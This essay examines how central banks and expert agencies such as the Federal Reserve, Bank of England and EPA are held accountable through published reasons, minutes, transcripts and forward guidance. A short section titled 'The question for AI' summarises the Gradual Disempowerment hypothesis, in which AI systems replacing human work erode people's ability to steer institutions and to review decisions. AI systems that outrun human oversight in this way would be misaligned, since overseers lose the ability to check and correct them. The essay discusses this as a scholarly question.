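# Central banks and expert agencies as precedents for accountable delegation through reasons

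## Why democracies delegate to experts and ask them for reasons

In the study of government, delegation means that an elected body gives another body the power to decide within a stated mandate. Under such mandates, central banks set interest rates and environmental agencies set limits on pollution. Most citizens and most legislators cannot check the economics or toxicology behind these decisions, so democracies ask the experts for reasons. Central banks publish minutes of their meetings, regulators explain each new rule, and officials testify before committees.

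The mandate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, shows how much a legislature can leave open. The Federal Reserve sets short-term interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Congress told it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but did not say what to do when those goals conflict. The Federal Reserve itself defined "stable prices" as inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption (van 't Klooster 2025, *Central Banks*).

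The other case is air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an "adequate margin of safety". In 2024 the agency lowered the annual limit for fine particles, commonly called soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The science narrowed the range of possible limits, but the agency still had to choose one. Its scientific advisers all judged 12 inadequate but disagreed on the replacement. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that most of them favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority one between 10 and 11.

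### Time, expertise and promises

Legislatures delegate such choices partly because their time is limited. A legislature could try to write down the right response to every situation, but new situations keep arising, and monetary policy is only one of many topics it must deal with. Van 't Klooster argues that this makes some discretion for unelected officials almost unavoidable, and that a parliament that does not set interest rates has more time for the annual budget.

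Expertise alone justifies less delegation than it seems to, though it is the reason people usually give. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, notes in his lecture slides, *Unelected Power* (2018), that an expert body could give public advice to a politician, who would then decide. The EPA is fairly close to that arrangement. The president can fire its head at any time, so an elected person has daily leverage over what the experts do. Expertise explains why the EPA exists, but it isn't enough to explain why the Federal Reserve is independent, meaning that its policymakers have job security and control over their own instruments and budget.

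Economists explain delegation by the problem of credible commitment, or time-inconsistency, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in 1977. Suppose a government sincerely promises low inflation. Lower interest rates raise employment and output for a while, so before an election the government has a motive to cut them and break its promise. Workers and firms can see that motive, so they build the expected inflation into wages and prices. The boost to jobs fades, and the inflation stays. The government would have done better to limit its own choices in advance, and it can do so by giving control of interest rates to officials with long, fixed terms.

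This raises the question of why the officials would keep the promise. Drawing on the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, Tucker (2020) answers in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* that politicians want votes, whereas technocrats want the esteem of the public and their professional peers for doing the job the law gave them. He concedes that this works only where people still grant such esteem, and only if the officials care about it more than about their next job or their own view of the public good. Published reasons also help, because people cannot admire officials for doing their job faithfully if they have no means of judging whether they did.

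Tucker's second argument for independence, which doesn't depend on expertise, is that keeping the elected executive away from the money supply protects the legislature's control of taxation. The power to create money is always potentially a power to tax, because a burst of inflation shrinks the real value of what the government owes. An executive with that power could raise resources without asking the legislature.

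Whatever its motive, delegation creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. The principal (here Congress) delegates a power, and the agent exercises it. The agent usually knows more. Congress can see afterwards that inflation reached 5 percent, but it cannot easily tell whether bad judgement or bad luck was the cause. The agent may also want different things, such as a quiet life, a good reputation among bankers, or a cleaner or dirtier environment than the law requires. Either condition alone would do little harm, but problems arise when the agent has different aims and the principal cannot see enough to correct it.

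The soot limit also shows that an agent can have more than one principal. Congress wrote the statute, but the president picks the people who run the EPA. Under President Trump, the agency asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own 2024 limit, arguing among other things that its previous leaders had acted unreasonably by ignoring the costs to business. The judges unanimously refused in June 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). To judge whether the EPA had strayed, a citizen would first have had to decide whether it was the agent of Congress or of the president.

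### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word more broadly, to mean openness or good government, but Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to tell whether a particular agency is accountable.

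For the Federal Reserve, the actor might be the FOMC and the forum a congressional committee. In the soot case, the forum was a court, which had delegated nothing to the EPA. A forum therefore need not be a principal, and Bovens stresses that in legal and professional accountability it often is not.

His definition requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies) often has no power to punish, but can expose a failure to a parliament that has that power.

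Publishing reasons satisfies only part of Bovens's definition of accountability. If an agency posts a long and honest explanation on its website, addressed to nobody in particular, and no committee, court or auditor ever takes it up, the agency has been transparent but not accountable. Bovens treats open government as a prerequisite for accountability because it may give a forum the information it needs. Consultation does not count as accountability either. Asking the public about a proposed rule may improve the rule and make people readier to accept it, but accountability requires an actor to defend what it has already done. Bovens admits that the distinction can be hard to draw in practice.

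Even if reasons are only one part of accountability, they could contribute to it in at least three ways. They might inform the public, discipline the person who has to write them, or give a forum something to test. Writers tend to treat these as the same thing, but a document can do one of them well and fail at the others.

When a central bank announces that it raised interest rates to bring inflation down, almost anyone can understand the reason. But the announcement gives people reviewing the decision little to test, because the same sentence would fit a rise of a quarter point or of two points. Few citizens will read far into a technical document on particle exposure and mortality, but a rival scientist can check whether the cited studies support a limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter, and a lawyer can check whether the agency failed to address an objection.

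The disciplining effect is harder to see because it happens before publication. Tucker argues that officials who must give reasons open themselves to challenge, and so have an incentive to be clear and consistent. An official who departs from past practice has to explain the exception. This could work even if very few people read the explanation, provided the official expects that a competent reader eventually will. Without that expectation, the writing may become a formality.

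Stated reasons also let a reviewer test a decision. *Reasoned Administration*, by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw (2007), illustrates this with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a US Supreme Court case about ending a person's welfare benefits. The Court held that the deciding official should state the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on, to show that it rested on the legal rules and what came out at the hearing. Without such a statement, the official could hold the hearing and then decide on other grounds, and no reviewer would be able to tell.

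Mashaw also describes a less obvious way that reasons help a principal. A legislature cannot watch every decision an agency makes, but it can require the agency to explain each one to the private citizens or companies affected, who have a strong interest in spotting mistakes and complaining about them. Their complaints let the legislature monitor the agency with little effort of its own. The general public does not need to understand the explanations, as long as somebody has the motive and skill to object.

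### Tucker's conditions for delegating

Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018), on which his slides draw, is probably the fullest attempt to say when a democracy may hand power to an agency that politicians do not control day to day. He separates the question of whether to delegate from the question of how.

He supports delegation only when public preferences about the purpose are broadly settled, there is a real problem of commitment, and the agency would not make big choices about who gets what or about basic values. The American Interest's review of the book, *Unelected Power* (2018), lists one more condition, that people can confidently expect the agency's instruments to work. The limit on distributive choices matters a great deal because problems of commitment run through every part of government, as *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory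 Review, observes. If those problems were enough to justify delegation, a legislature could hand over nearly everything, including taxes.

On how, four of his precepts bear most directly on reasons:

- The legislature sets a clear objective, after public debate, and outsiders can monitor whether the agency meets it.
- The agency does not make large distributive trade-offs on its own, because the legislature has settled them in the mandate.
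- The agency publishes operating principles that state how it intends to use its discretion.
- The agency is open enough for the elected assembly to oversee it, and the assembly decides whether to keep, amend or repeal the whole regime.

The clear objective comes first because the others depend on it. A promise to pursue a vague goal hardly constrains anyone. A specific goal also limits how far politicians can quietly change policy by changing the personnel. Published operating principles then address what the objective leaves open. The agency explains its exceptions and signals changes of approach in advance, and outsiders can compare its later decisions with its earlier statements.

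Tucker's precept on oversight separates two kinds of accountability. The agency answers to the legislature for how it has used its power, and legislators answer to voters for granting that power and letting it continue. Neither works, he argues, unless legislators understand what they delegated, but they do not have to understand all of it. He tests this on a proposal to write a formula for interest rates into law. Most such formulas depend on the equilibrium real interest rate, roughly the inflation-adjusted rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slackens. Tucker doubts that legislators could explain this to a constituent, but he expects that they could explain why low and stable inflation is good and why a public target helps. So democratic control applies to the goal, which lay people can understand and check, while experts remain in charge of the method.

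A public inflation target comes close to what Tucker wants, although he thinks the Federal Reserve should have consulted the public on the number instead of only discussing it privately with members of Congress. He lists the EPA's mandate among the vague ones. The difficult word in it is "adequate", since people who agree about the health studies can still disagree about how much safety is adequate. He still worries less about the EPA, because the president's control over it gives its decisions some democratic legitimacy.

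There is good reason to doubt that the conditions hold even where they should hold best. Van 't Klooster does not think it inherently undemocratic to leave important decisions to unelected officials, but he denies that central bankers avoid distributive choices. He cites an estimate that the Bank of England's large bond purchases added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households and an average of £350,000 to that of the richest tenth. Whatever the officials intended, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agency makes no big distributive choices. The American Interest calls the criteria demanding and perhaps rarely satisfied, and reports Tucker's admission that the rule about clear goals is mostly not followed. Tucker also recognises that members of Congress save time and avoid blame by writing vague mandates, so they have little to gain from applying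 his principles. The principles fairly often fail to describe existing agencies, and are more useful for identifying what is missing when an agency's reasons satisfy no one.

### Mashaw on reasons and legitimacy

For Tucker, reasons serve a chain of control that starts and ends with elected representatives. Mashaw thinks this chain is too weak to make an agency's decisions legitimate. The EPA is connected to voters through the Congress that created it and the president who appoints its head, and he calls that electoral connection "notoriously thin". Neither voters nor members of Congress chose 9 micrograms over 10.

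Mashaw argues that people accept officials' decisions largely because they believe, as the sociologist Max Weber noted, that officials act on specialised knowledge. The only evidence that an agency has used such knowledge is the explanation it gives. His moral argument is that a democracy treats each person as an end and as someone capable of reasoning. By giving reasons instead of simply commanding, officials treat the people under their authority as able to assess and dispute decisions, not as objects. A citizen who dislikes a decision can still accept it as legitimate if it can be explained as a plausible attempt to serve some shared purpose. According to the publisher's description, Mashaw goes further in his later book, *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, arguing that reasoned administration is truer to democratic values than lawmaking by courts or legislatures.

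American law mostly treats the duty to give reasons as an aid to something else, such as a fair hearing or judicial review. A factory owner who can sue over a soot limit will therefore get an explanation. Someone with asthma who wants the agency to enforce a limit against that factory generally has no right to a hearing or judicial review when the agency declines to act, and so often has no right to reasons either. If the government owes people reasons because they are citizens, as Mashaw believes, this difference in treatment is indefensible.

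Tucker would not accept this as sufficient. He says in his slides that judges who guard against arbitrary power cannot cure a democratic deficit, and the same objection applies to a well-argued explanation from an agency that nobody can vote out. An agency might reason impeccably toward a goal the public never endorsed. Mashaw can reply that elections do not settle such details anyway, and he seems right about that. His account is less convincing on who has to understand the reasons. He asks that officials be able to give reasons that those subject to a decision could affirm, but he largely leaves open whether citizens must be able to follow those reasons or whether it is enough that a few specialists can.

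### The question for AI

That gap widens if AI systems do much of an institution's analysis, drafting or deciding. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, as AI replaces human labour and thinking, without any sudden seizure of power. It argues that all three serve human interests largely because they depend on human participation, so elections and oversight boards could continue to exist while people lose the ability to steer what happens, perhaps permanently. The hypothesis is contested, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it along with another scenario of the same kind. But part of it resembles a problem that central banks and regulators already pose, which is whether published reasons can keep people in charge of institutions whose work they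 do not understand. Legislators who cannot follow a central banker's model can summon the central banker, and other economists can assess the model for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI decision-making might be too complex for meaningful human review, and that any review might itself have to rely on more AI.

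## Minutes, votes and transcripts: publishing how a committee decided

Central banks publish their reasons at several levels of detail. A rate-setting committee usually issues a short statement with each decision, giving the new interest rate and a few paragraphs on why. Minutes, an edited summary of the discussion, come out the same day or some weeks later. Many committees also disclose how each member voted, and a few release near-verbatim transcripts after some years. Outsiders can use the votes to check whether everyone agreed with the statement, and the transcripts to check whether the minutes described the argument fairly.

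They need a check like this because committees approve their own minutes. Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets UK interest rates, agree the text line by line, according to Kevin Warsh's *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014). The Bank commissioned this review from Warsh, a former governor of the Federal Reserve. Agreeing the text protects members from being misquoted, but it also lets them decide how their own reasoning is presented.

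### What three central banks put on record

The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) differ most in how much they attach to named individuals.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the discussion | Minutes after three weeks | Minutes on the day of the decision | "Account" after about four weeks |
| Votes | By name, same day | By name, same day | Not published |
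| Individual reasons | Statement gives each dissenter's preference; minutes mostly omit names | Short signed statement from every member | Mostly without names |
| Transcript | Whole meeting, after five years | Decision-making session only, after eight years | None; formal minutes after 30 years |

The Bank of England has changed its practice the most. It used to publish minutes and votes two weeks after a decision. After Warsh's review, The Independent reported, the Bank planned to publish minutes on the day of the decision from August 2015 and transcripts after eight years, starting in March 2023. The minutes used to describe mostly the views of groups of members who voted the same way. Since November 2025, after a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting by former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, they have included a short statement from each member under the member's own name.

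The ECB published no account of its meetings before 2015, although its president explained decisions at a press conference. The accounts it now publishes explain why the Governing Council acted but do not name who held which view, so readers cannot hold a particular member to one. The usual defence of leaving out names is that most Governing Council members head national central banks. If their votes were public, politicians and newspapers at home could press them to put the national interest ahead of the euro area's.

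The table covers only the record of past meetings. It excludes officials' statements about future policy, which the Federal Reserve cut back in 2026.

### What the votes leave out

Even a named vote can hide a lot of disagreement. Meade (2005) read FOMC transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member voiced agreement with the interest rate proposed by the chair, Alan Greenspan. Members disagreed aloud about 30 percent of the time but formally dissented in only about 7.5 percent of votes, so many evidently argued for a different rate and then voted for the chair's. Meade points to a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40 percent in private conference votes and 9 percent in official decisions.

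Members of the Bank of England's MPC dissent more readily than FOMC members. Meade puts their dissent rate at 17 percent in the committee's early years. Warsh adds that the governor of the Bank was in the minority nine times between 1997 and 2014, which never happened to Greenspan or Bernanke. He attributes this to the principle that each MPC member has one vote and is expected to use it independently. At the FOMC, the bar for dissent is traditionally high. So even if two central banks follow the same rule on publishing votes, an outsider will learn much more from the committee whose members are willing to be outvoted.

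To find out what FOMC members actually thought, Meade needed the transcripts. The Federal Reserve had not planned to publish them.

### The 1993 disclosure

In the mid-1970s, Federal Reserve staff began taping FOMC meetings to help them write the minutes. They typed up the discussion almost word for word before recording over the tapes, and kept a copy of the typescript in the archive. Committee members believed that the staff erased the tapes, and most did not know that the typescript existed.

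Henry B. Gonzalez, the chairman of the House Banking Committee, forced the matter into public view. He was angry about the Federal Reserve's secrecy and about leaks of sensitive information to the markets, and his committee held two hearings on transparency in October 1993. According to *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), most FOMC members learned of the typescripts during a conference call on October 15, while preparing for the second hearing. Greenspan was evasive with Congress at first. He also argued against releasing any verbatim record, because members used the meetings to try out half-formed ideas. He feared that if they expected publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

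As the pressure grew, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year lag. It did not formally extend the policy to future meetings until February 1995, but from November 1993 members largely assumed that the public would eventually read every word they said.

The change in November 1993 provides a nearly ideal test of how publication affects a committee. Earlier transcripts show how members talked when they thought no outsider would ever know what they said, and later ones show how many of the same people talked when they expected an audience. Nobody made the change because of the quality of the discussion, and it surprised most members, although four had found out about the typescripts earlier that year.

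### Discipline and conformity

Financial markets can't learn much about interest rates from a transcript published five years late. Hansen and colleagues therefore expect publication to work mainly through what economists call career concerns. Officials care what outsiders think of their ability, whether because a good reputation leads to a better job or because they enjoy being thought experts. This argument applies only to officials with a reputation to lose, and an AI system may not have one.

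The theory predicts two effects. The first is discipline. If outsiders can see how well prepared a member is, the member has more reason to prepare. In a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, an official chooses a level of effort, a, at which the cost of a little more effort equals what it will add to the official's reputation:

g′(a) = Σ βˢ · p / (k + s·p), summed over future periods s = 1, 2, 3, …

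Here g′(a) is the marginal cost of effort, β is the weight the official puts on the future, p is how precisely outsiders can observe the official's performance, and k is how precisely they already know the official's ability. Publishing transcripts raises p, which makes every term in the sum larger, so the official works harder. A long track record raises k and makes the terms smaller, because one more good performance will hardly change what outsiders think of the official's ability.

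The second effect is conformity. Members who are unsure of their own judgement may prefer being wrong with everyone else to being wrong alone, which a public record makes more embarrassing. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described something like this when he said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more moderately. In theory, the opposite could also happen, because members who know how good they are may exaggerate their disagreements to look clever. Evidence is needed to tell which way publication distorts what members say.

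Both effects should be strongest in newcomers, about whom outsiders know least. This prediction turns out to matter a lot for the research design.

### Less disagreement after 1993

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the 1993 disclosure as an experiment. Using the coded record of what members said about Greenspan's proposals, they found that members voiced less disagreement once they expected publication. Voting members expressed 48 dissenting opinions between 1989 and 1992 and 27 between 1994 and 1997, a fall of more than 40 percent.

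Members also became less likely to speak against a proposal and then vote for it. Changing your mind during a meeting can look like weakness on a public record. In a summary of the research for VoxEU, an economics website, Meade and Stasavage add that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were frequent before 1993 and that prepared statements became more common afterwards. This evidence seems to support Greenspan's prediction. But members without a vote became more likely to voice disagreement after 1993, which is hard to explain if publication simply made people timid.

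The study is weak because it compares averages before and after a single date, and other things changed in those years. As Warsh points out, Greenspan's reputation was growing, which could have made members defer to him with or without transcripts. The economy was in a different phase. The Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, and the Federal Reserve may have wanted to appear more united in public. Each of these could have contributed to the drop from 48 to 27.

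### What members talked about

Hansen and colleagues tried to get around this problem and to look for discipline as well as conformity. They used the transcripts of all 149 regular meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, about 5.5 million words in total, and concentrated on two parts of each meeting. In the first, members report on the state of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. In the second, Greenspan opens with his view of the right policy and the others respond. Discipline should show up mainly in the prepared reports, and conformity in the responses to Greenspan.

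To measure what members talked about, the researchers used a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities attached, and each speech is a mixture of topics. A speech might be 30 percent about inflation and 10 percent about trade, for example. The researchers set the number of topics at 40 but did not specify their subjects.

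Only some of these topics relate to a member's policy views. Reports on regional business conditions, for example, take up much of the economic discussion but reveal little about what the speaker wants to do with interest rates. The researchers therefore kept only the topics that best predicted spoken disagreement in Meade's data, 12 for the economic discussion and 10 for the policy discussion. They then measured how widely a member's remarks were spread across these topics, how closely the member's mix of topics matched the committee average, and how likely someone with that mix was to agree with Greenspan. They also counted words, statements, questions and numbers.

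For the main tests they used the four years on either side of the disclosure and the 19 members who were serving when it happened. The basic model, a difference-in-differences regression, is:

y = α + δ + η·E + φ·(T × E) + error

The outcome y might be the number of questions a member asked in a meeting. The term α captures the member's habits, and δ captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession or Greenspan's standing. E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, and T is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The coefficient φ measures how much the gap between experienced and inexperienced members changed after the disclosure. If career concerns affected behavior, newcomers should have changed more than veterans.

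The table gives the main results as percentages of the average before November 1993. The right-hand column compares a newcomer's change with that of a colleague who has 20 more years of experience.

| Measure | Part of the meeting | Average change after 1993 | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | Economy | +53% | +48% |
| Share of time on data topics | Economy | No clear change | +24% |
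| Numbers cited | Policy | +45% | +78% |
| Words spoken | Policy | +30% | No clear difference |
| Statements made | Policy | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | Policy | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated probability of voicing no dissent | Policy | No clear change | +3.5% |

On average, members spoke about 30 percent more words in the policy discussion, but they interacted less, making roughly one fewer statement per meeting and asking fewer questions. Some of this change may come from how the transcripts were prepared. The Federal Reserve began to edit them lightly after 1993 and could have removed short interjections. But editing would not easily explain why newcomers changed so much more than veterans.

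Compared with their senior colleagues, newcomers brought more data to the economic discussion and covered a wider range of topics than before, which fits the idea that they had prepared more. In the policy discussion, they covered a narrower range of topics, asked far fewer questions and became slightly less likely to disagree with the chair, which fits the idea that they were conforming.

The evidence on disagreement is fairly weak. The 3.5 percent effect is small, and it loses statistical significance when the researchers use 70 topics instead of 40. When they used Meade and Stasavage's original measure of spoken dissent in their own model, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans, although the estimate had the expected sign. The case for conformity rests more on newcomers withdrawing from the discussion than on counts of objections.

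There is a similar doubt about discipline. Hansen and colleagues ran a placebo test, treating October 1990 as the date of disclosure and looking for effects that should not have been there. They found almost nothing significant. But the estimated newcomer effect on numbers cited in the economic discussion was 47.5 percent, about as large as the real one, and it was not significant only because the estimate was imprecise. They attribute it to noise, which is reasonable. The numbers cited in the policy discussion are better evidence, because the placebo estimate there went in the opposite direction.

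### Which effect was stronger

Better preparation should make a member's contributions more informative, and conformity should make them less so. To compare these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured influence using the idea behind Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A committee member counts as influential if other influential members go on to talk about the topics that member raised. They measured this within meetings, from the economic discussion to the policy discussion, and across meetings, from one policy discussion to the next.

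After the disclosure, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. From one meeting to the next, the gain was 0.8 to 5.5 percent for influence on the whole committee and 1.6 to 12.4 percent for influence on Greenspan alone, depending on how the researchers measured the similarity of topics. Greenspan's attention mattered most because the committee rarely if ever adopted a policy that he did not favour. Newcomers took less part in the debate, but their colleagues took up more of what they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

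This argument is ingenious, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "transparency worked". The score measures whether others took up a topic, and they could take up a bad one. It is also relative, so newcomers can gain only if veterans lose, and the committee as a whole need not have become better informed. The regressions have the same limit because they compare newcomers with veterans, which removes any change common to both groups. If publication made the entire committee more guarded, the term δ would absorb that loss. The researchers say that their finding does not imply that US monetary policy improved after 1993.

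The evidence also comes from one committee under one unusually dominant chair. Warsh, who sat on the FOMC from 2006 to 2011, doubts that experience is a good stand-in for career concerns, because he thinks people stop behaving like newcomers fairly quickly. When the researchers responded by dropping each member's first few meetings, their results weakened somewhat but mostly held. When they dropped the governors and kept only Greenspan and the regional reserve bank presidents, the results became stronger. One explanation they offer is that regional presidents answer to their own boards of directors and also face scrutiny from Congress. If so, publication has more effect on officials who answer to somebody in particular.

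The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Meade and Stasavage looked only at dissent and found that publication discouraged it. Hansen and colleagues found signs of the same harm, but they also looked for a benefit. Together, the studies make it quite likely that officials prepare more and think aloud less when they expect a competent reader, even one who won't see the transcript for five years.

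### Whether the real debate moved elsewhere

Neither study can show what members said outside the meeting. If they settled their disagreements beforehand, the debate in the transcript would be staged, and outsiders would know less than they thought about how the committee decided.

The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey analysed the transcripts and interviewed many FOMC members. Warsh reports her finding that set-piece speeches became more prominent over time, perhaps because publication drove the real discussion into unrecorded "pre-meetings". She also found that the timing of the shift did not fit the 1993 decision very well, and concluded that other causes probably contributed too.

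Members did talk outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain how he was leaning. Warsh never saw members trying to avoid the transcripts, but he writes that with 19 participants and about 60 staff in the room, some discussion inevitably happened in small groups, and hallway conversations between two or three members were not uncommon. The Federal Reserve follows rules close to those of the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings. These rules discourage the whole committee from meeting in private but do not stop two members from talking.

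Hansen and colleagues reply that regional presidents work far from Washington and have fewer chances for such conversations, and that their results are stronger among the presidents. This is a good answer to the charge that pre-meetings produced their findings, but a weaker one to the charge that debate moved out of the meetings, since nobody knows how much private discussion took place before 1993. A rule on publishing meetings may do little to constrain a chair who can speak privately with nearby colleagues.

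### Delay and a protected first day

Central banks can try to keep the benefits of publication and reduce the damage by waiting longer to publish or by leaving out part of the discussion.

Britain faced this choice in 2014, after an episode much like the one in Washington. According to an LSE blog, Andrew Tyrie, then chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked why the MPC did not publish transcripts as the Federal Reserve did. The Bank confirmed that it taped the meetings and deleted the recordings once the minutes were out. It then commissioned Warsh's review.

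Warsh listened to the recordings and found that the two days of discussion were quite different. On the first day, members tried out explanations for puzzles in the data, questioned each other and dropped ideas that did not work. On the second, each member explained which policy they favoured and why, often with evidence selected to support their case. He concluded that publication would endanger the first day's discussion but do little harm to the second's. He advised the Bank to stop recording the first day and to publish transcripts of the second after five to ten years.

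To make up for the missing transcripts, Warsh wanted the minutes to give a fuller account of the first day, including the rival explanations that members had considered and how much weight they gave each. He also wanted the Bank to publish the main staff briefing papers with the transcripts, so that later experts could see what the members had known when they decided.

The Bank adopted the division between the two days. Hansen and colleagues approved, arguing that members who read from scripts have already done their thinking, so publication can only encourage them to think better beforehand. The LSE, where Schonhardt-Bailey works, credits her research with helping to resist calls to publish everything. Warsh disclosed in his review that Schonhardt-Bailey's husband, Andrew Bailey, was then a deputy governor of the Bank and had advised on the research.

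The arrangement has a drawback that Warsh rather underplays. By his own account, the genuine deliberation happens on the first day, which outsiders can now never check. If the minutes leave out an argument that the committee found embarrassing, no recording will reveal it. A transcript of prepared speeches only partly guards against Mashaw's worry that officials may decide on grounds they never state.

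Delaying publication also involves a trade-off. Warsh wanted a lag long enough that members would feel free to change their minds, and he considered the length of business cycles and of members' terms in setting it. But the conformity and discipline effects both arise because members expect to be read, so a longer lag probably weakens both. Four of the nine MPC members come from outside the Bank and can serve at most two three-year terms. With an eight-year lag, all four will have left before the Bank publishes the transcript. Their reputations may still suffer, but Parliament can't question them about it as serving members, and the government can't consider it when deciding whether to reappoint them.

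Transcripts published after a long delay are useful for historical research. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025), for example, assembles a new dataset of FOMC discussions from 1966 to 1990. For holding current members to account, the Bank of England's signed statements look more useful than its transcripts. Each statement gives a member's own case for a vote, which is much of what the member would say on the second day of the meeting, and it reaches Parliament before the member's next vote.

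## Forward guidance: saying in advance how decisions will be made

Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about the likely future path of its policy, or about the conditions that will govern it. Unlike minutes, votes and transcripts, it concerns decisions that the committee has yet to make. For example, a central bank might hint that its next change in interest rates will probably be a cut, or pledge to leave rates alone until unemployment falls to a stated level.

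Forward guidance is appealing as a tool of accountability because outsiders can check whether a decision followed from the reasons given beforehand. An official who explains a decision only afterward can choose whichever explanation fits it best. Tucker wanted published operating principles for much the same purpose. But central banks adopted guidance mainly because it moves interest rates, and they have tended to drop it when they thought it moved rates badly.

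### How a statement changes interest rates today

A central bank directly controls only a very short-term interest rate, while most households and companies borrow for years at a time. Someone with money to lend for two years can make a single two-year loan, or lend for one year and then lend again. The two choices have to pay about the same, so the long-term rate is roughly an average of the short-term rates that lenders expect:

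R = (i₁ + i₂ + … + iₙ) / n + term premium

R is the yearly rate on an n-year loan, i₁ is this year's short-term rate, and i₂ to iₙ are the short-term rates lenders expect in later years. The term premium is the extra return they want for tying up their money.

Suppose the short-term rate is 4 percent, lenders expect it to stay there, and the term premium is zero. A two-year loan then costs 4 percent a year. If the central bank convinces lenders that next year's rate will be 3 percent, the cost falls to 3.5 percent before the central bank has changed its own rate.

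Forward guidance can also help raise borrowing costs. In *Is it a problem if the Fed speaks too much?* (Mena, 2026), the economist Derek Tang says that Federal Reserve officials used speeches and projections in 2022 to show they were serious about raising rates. Borrowing costs rose in anticipation, so in his view the officials did not have to raise their own rate as far.

### Reaction functions

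Lenders base these expectations on how they think the central bank responds to news about the economy. Economists call that pattern of response a reaction function. The best-known example is a rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the short-term rate the central bank should set, π is inflation, and 2 is the inflation target. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it can sustain, and r* is the equilibrium real interest rate, which Tucker doubted legislators could explain to a constituent. Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each extra point of inflation raises the recommended rate by 1.5 points. If the rate rose by less than inflation did, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms just when the economy needed cooling.

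In August 2026, US inflation over the previous 12 months was 3.7 percent. The Federal Reserve's chair thought the labour market was consistent with full employment, so it seems fair to set the output gap at zero. With Taylor's original r* of 2, the rule gives 2 + 3.7 + 0.85 + 0 = 6.55 percent. With an r* of 1, it gives 5.55 percent. The Federal Reserve's actual target range was 3.5 to 3.75 percent.

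This gap of two or three points doesn't prove that the Federal Reserve was wrong. War in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, and a central bank can reasonably wait to see whether such a rise fades. But if the Federal Reserve had published the rule as its own, it would have owed Congress an explanation for departing from it. Even a formula leaves room for judgment, because nobody can observe r*, and changing the estimate by one point changes the prescribed interest rate by one point.

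### Forecasts and promises

*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) divides guidance into two kinds. It calls a forecast of the economy and of the central bank's likely response "Delphic", after the oracle at Delphi. It calls a commitment "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

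A central bank that gives Delphic guidance can change course without breaking a promise if the economy surprises it. With Odyssean guidance, it promises to do something later that it may not want to do when the time comes. A central bank needs Odyssean guidance mostly when its rate is near zero and can't go much lower. It can still promise to keep the rate low for longer than usual, even after the economy recovers and inflation picks up. If people believe the promise, long-term rates fall now.

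A central bank that promises to tolerate a little more inflation is tempted to raise rates early once the recovery has arrived. This is the reverse of the commitment problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

Michael Woodford's *Methods of Policy Accommodation at the Interest-Rate Lower Bound* (2012) argues that confusing the two kinds can do harm. If people take "rates will stay low" as a forecast, they may conclude that the central bank expects a long slump, and spend less. Campbell and colleagues found some sign of this in earlier data. When the Federal Reserve led markets to expect higher rates, private forecasters tended to expect lower unemployment, as if they had heard good news about the economy.

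Whether forward guidance is a forecast or a promise matters for accountability because breaking a promise is closer to misconduct than getting a forecast wrong. In practice, central banks attach so many conditions to their guidance that it is often hard to tell which they have given.

### The Bank of England's 7 percent threshold

On August 7, 2013, five weeks after Mark Carney became governor, the Bank of England said it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank expected it to take about three years to reach the threshold.

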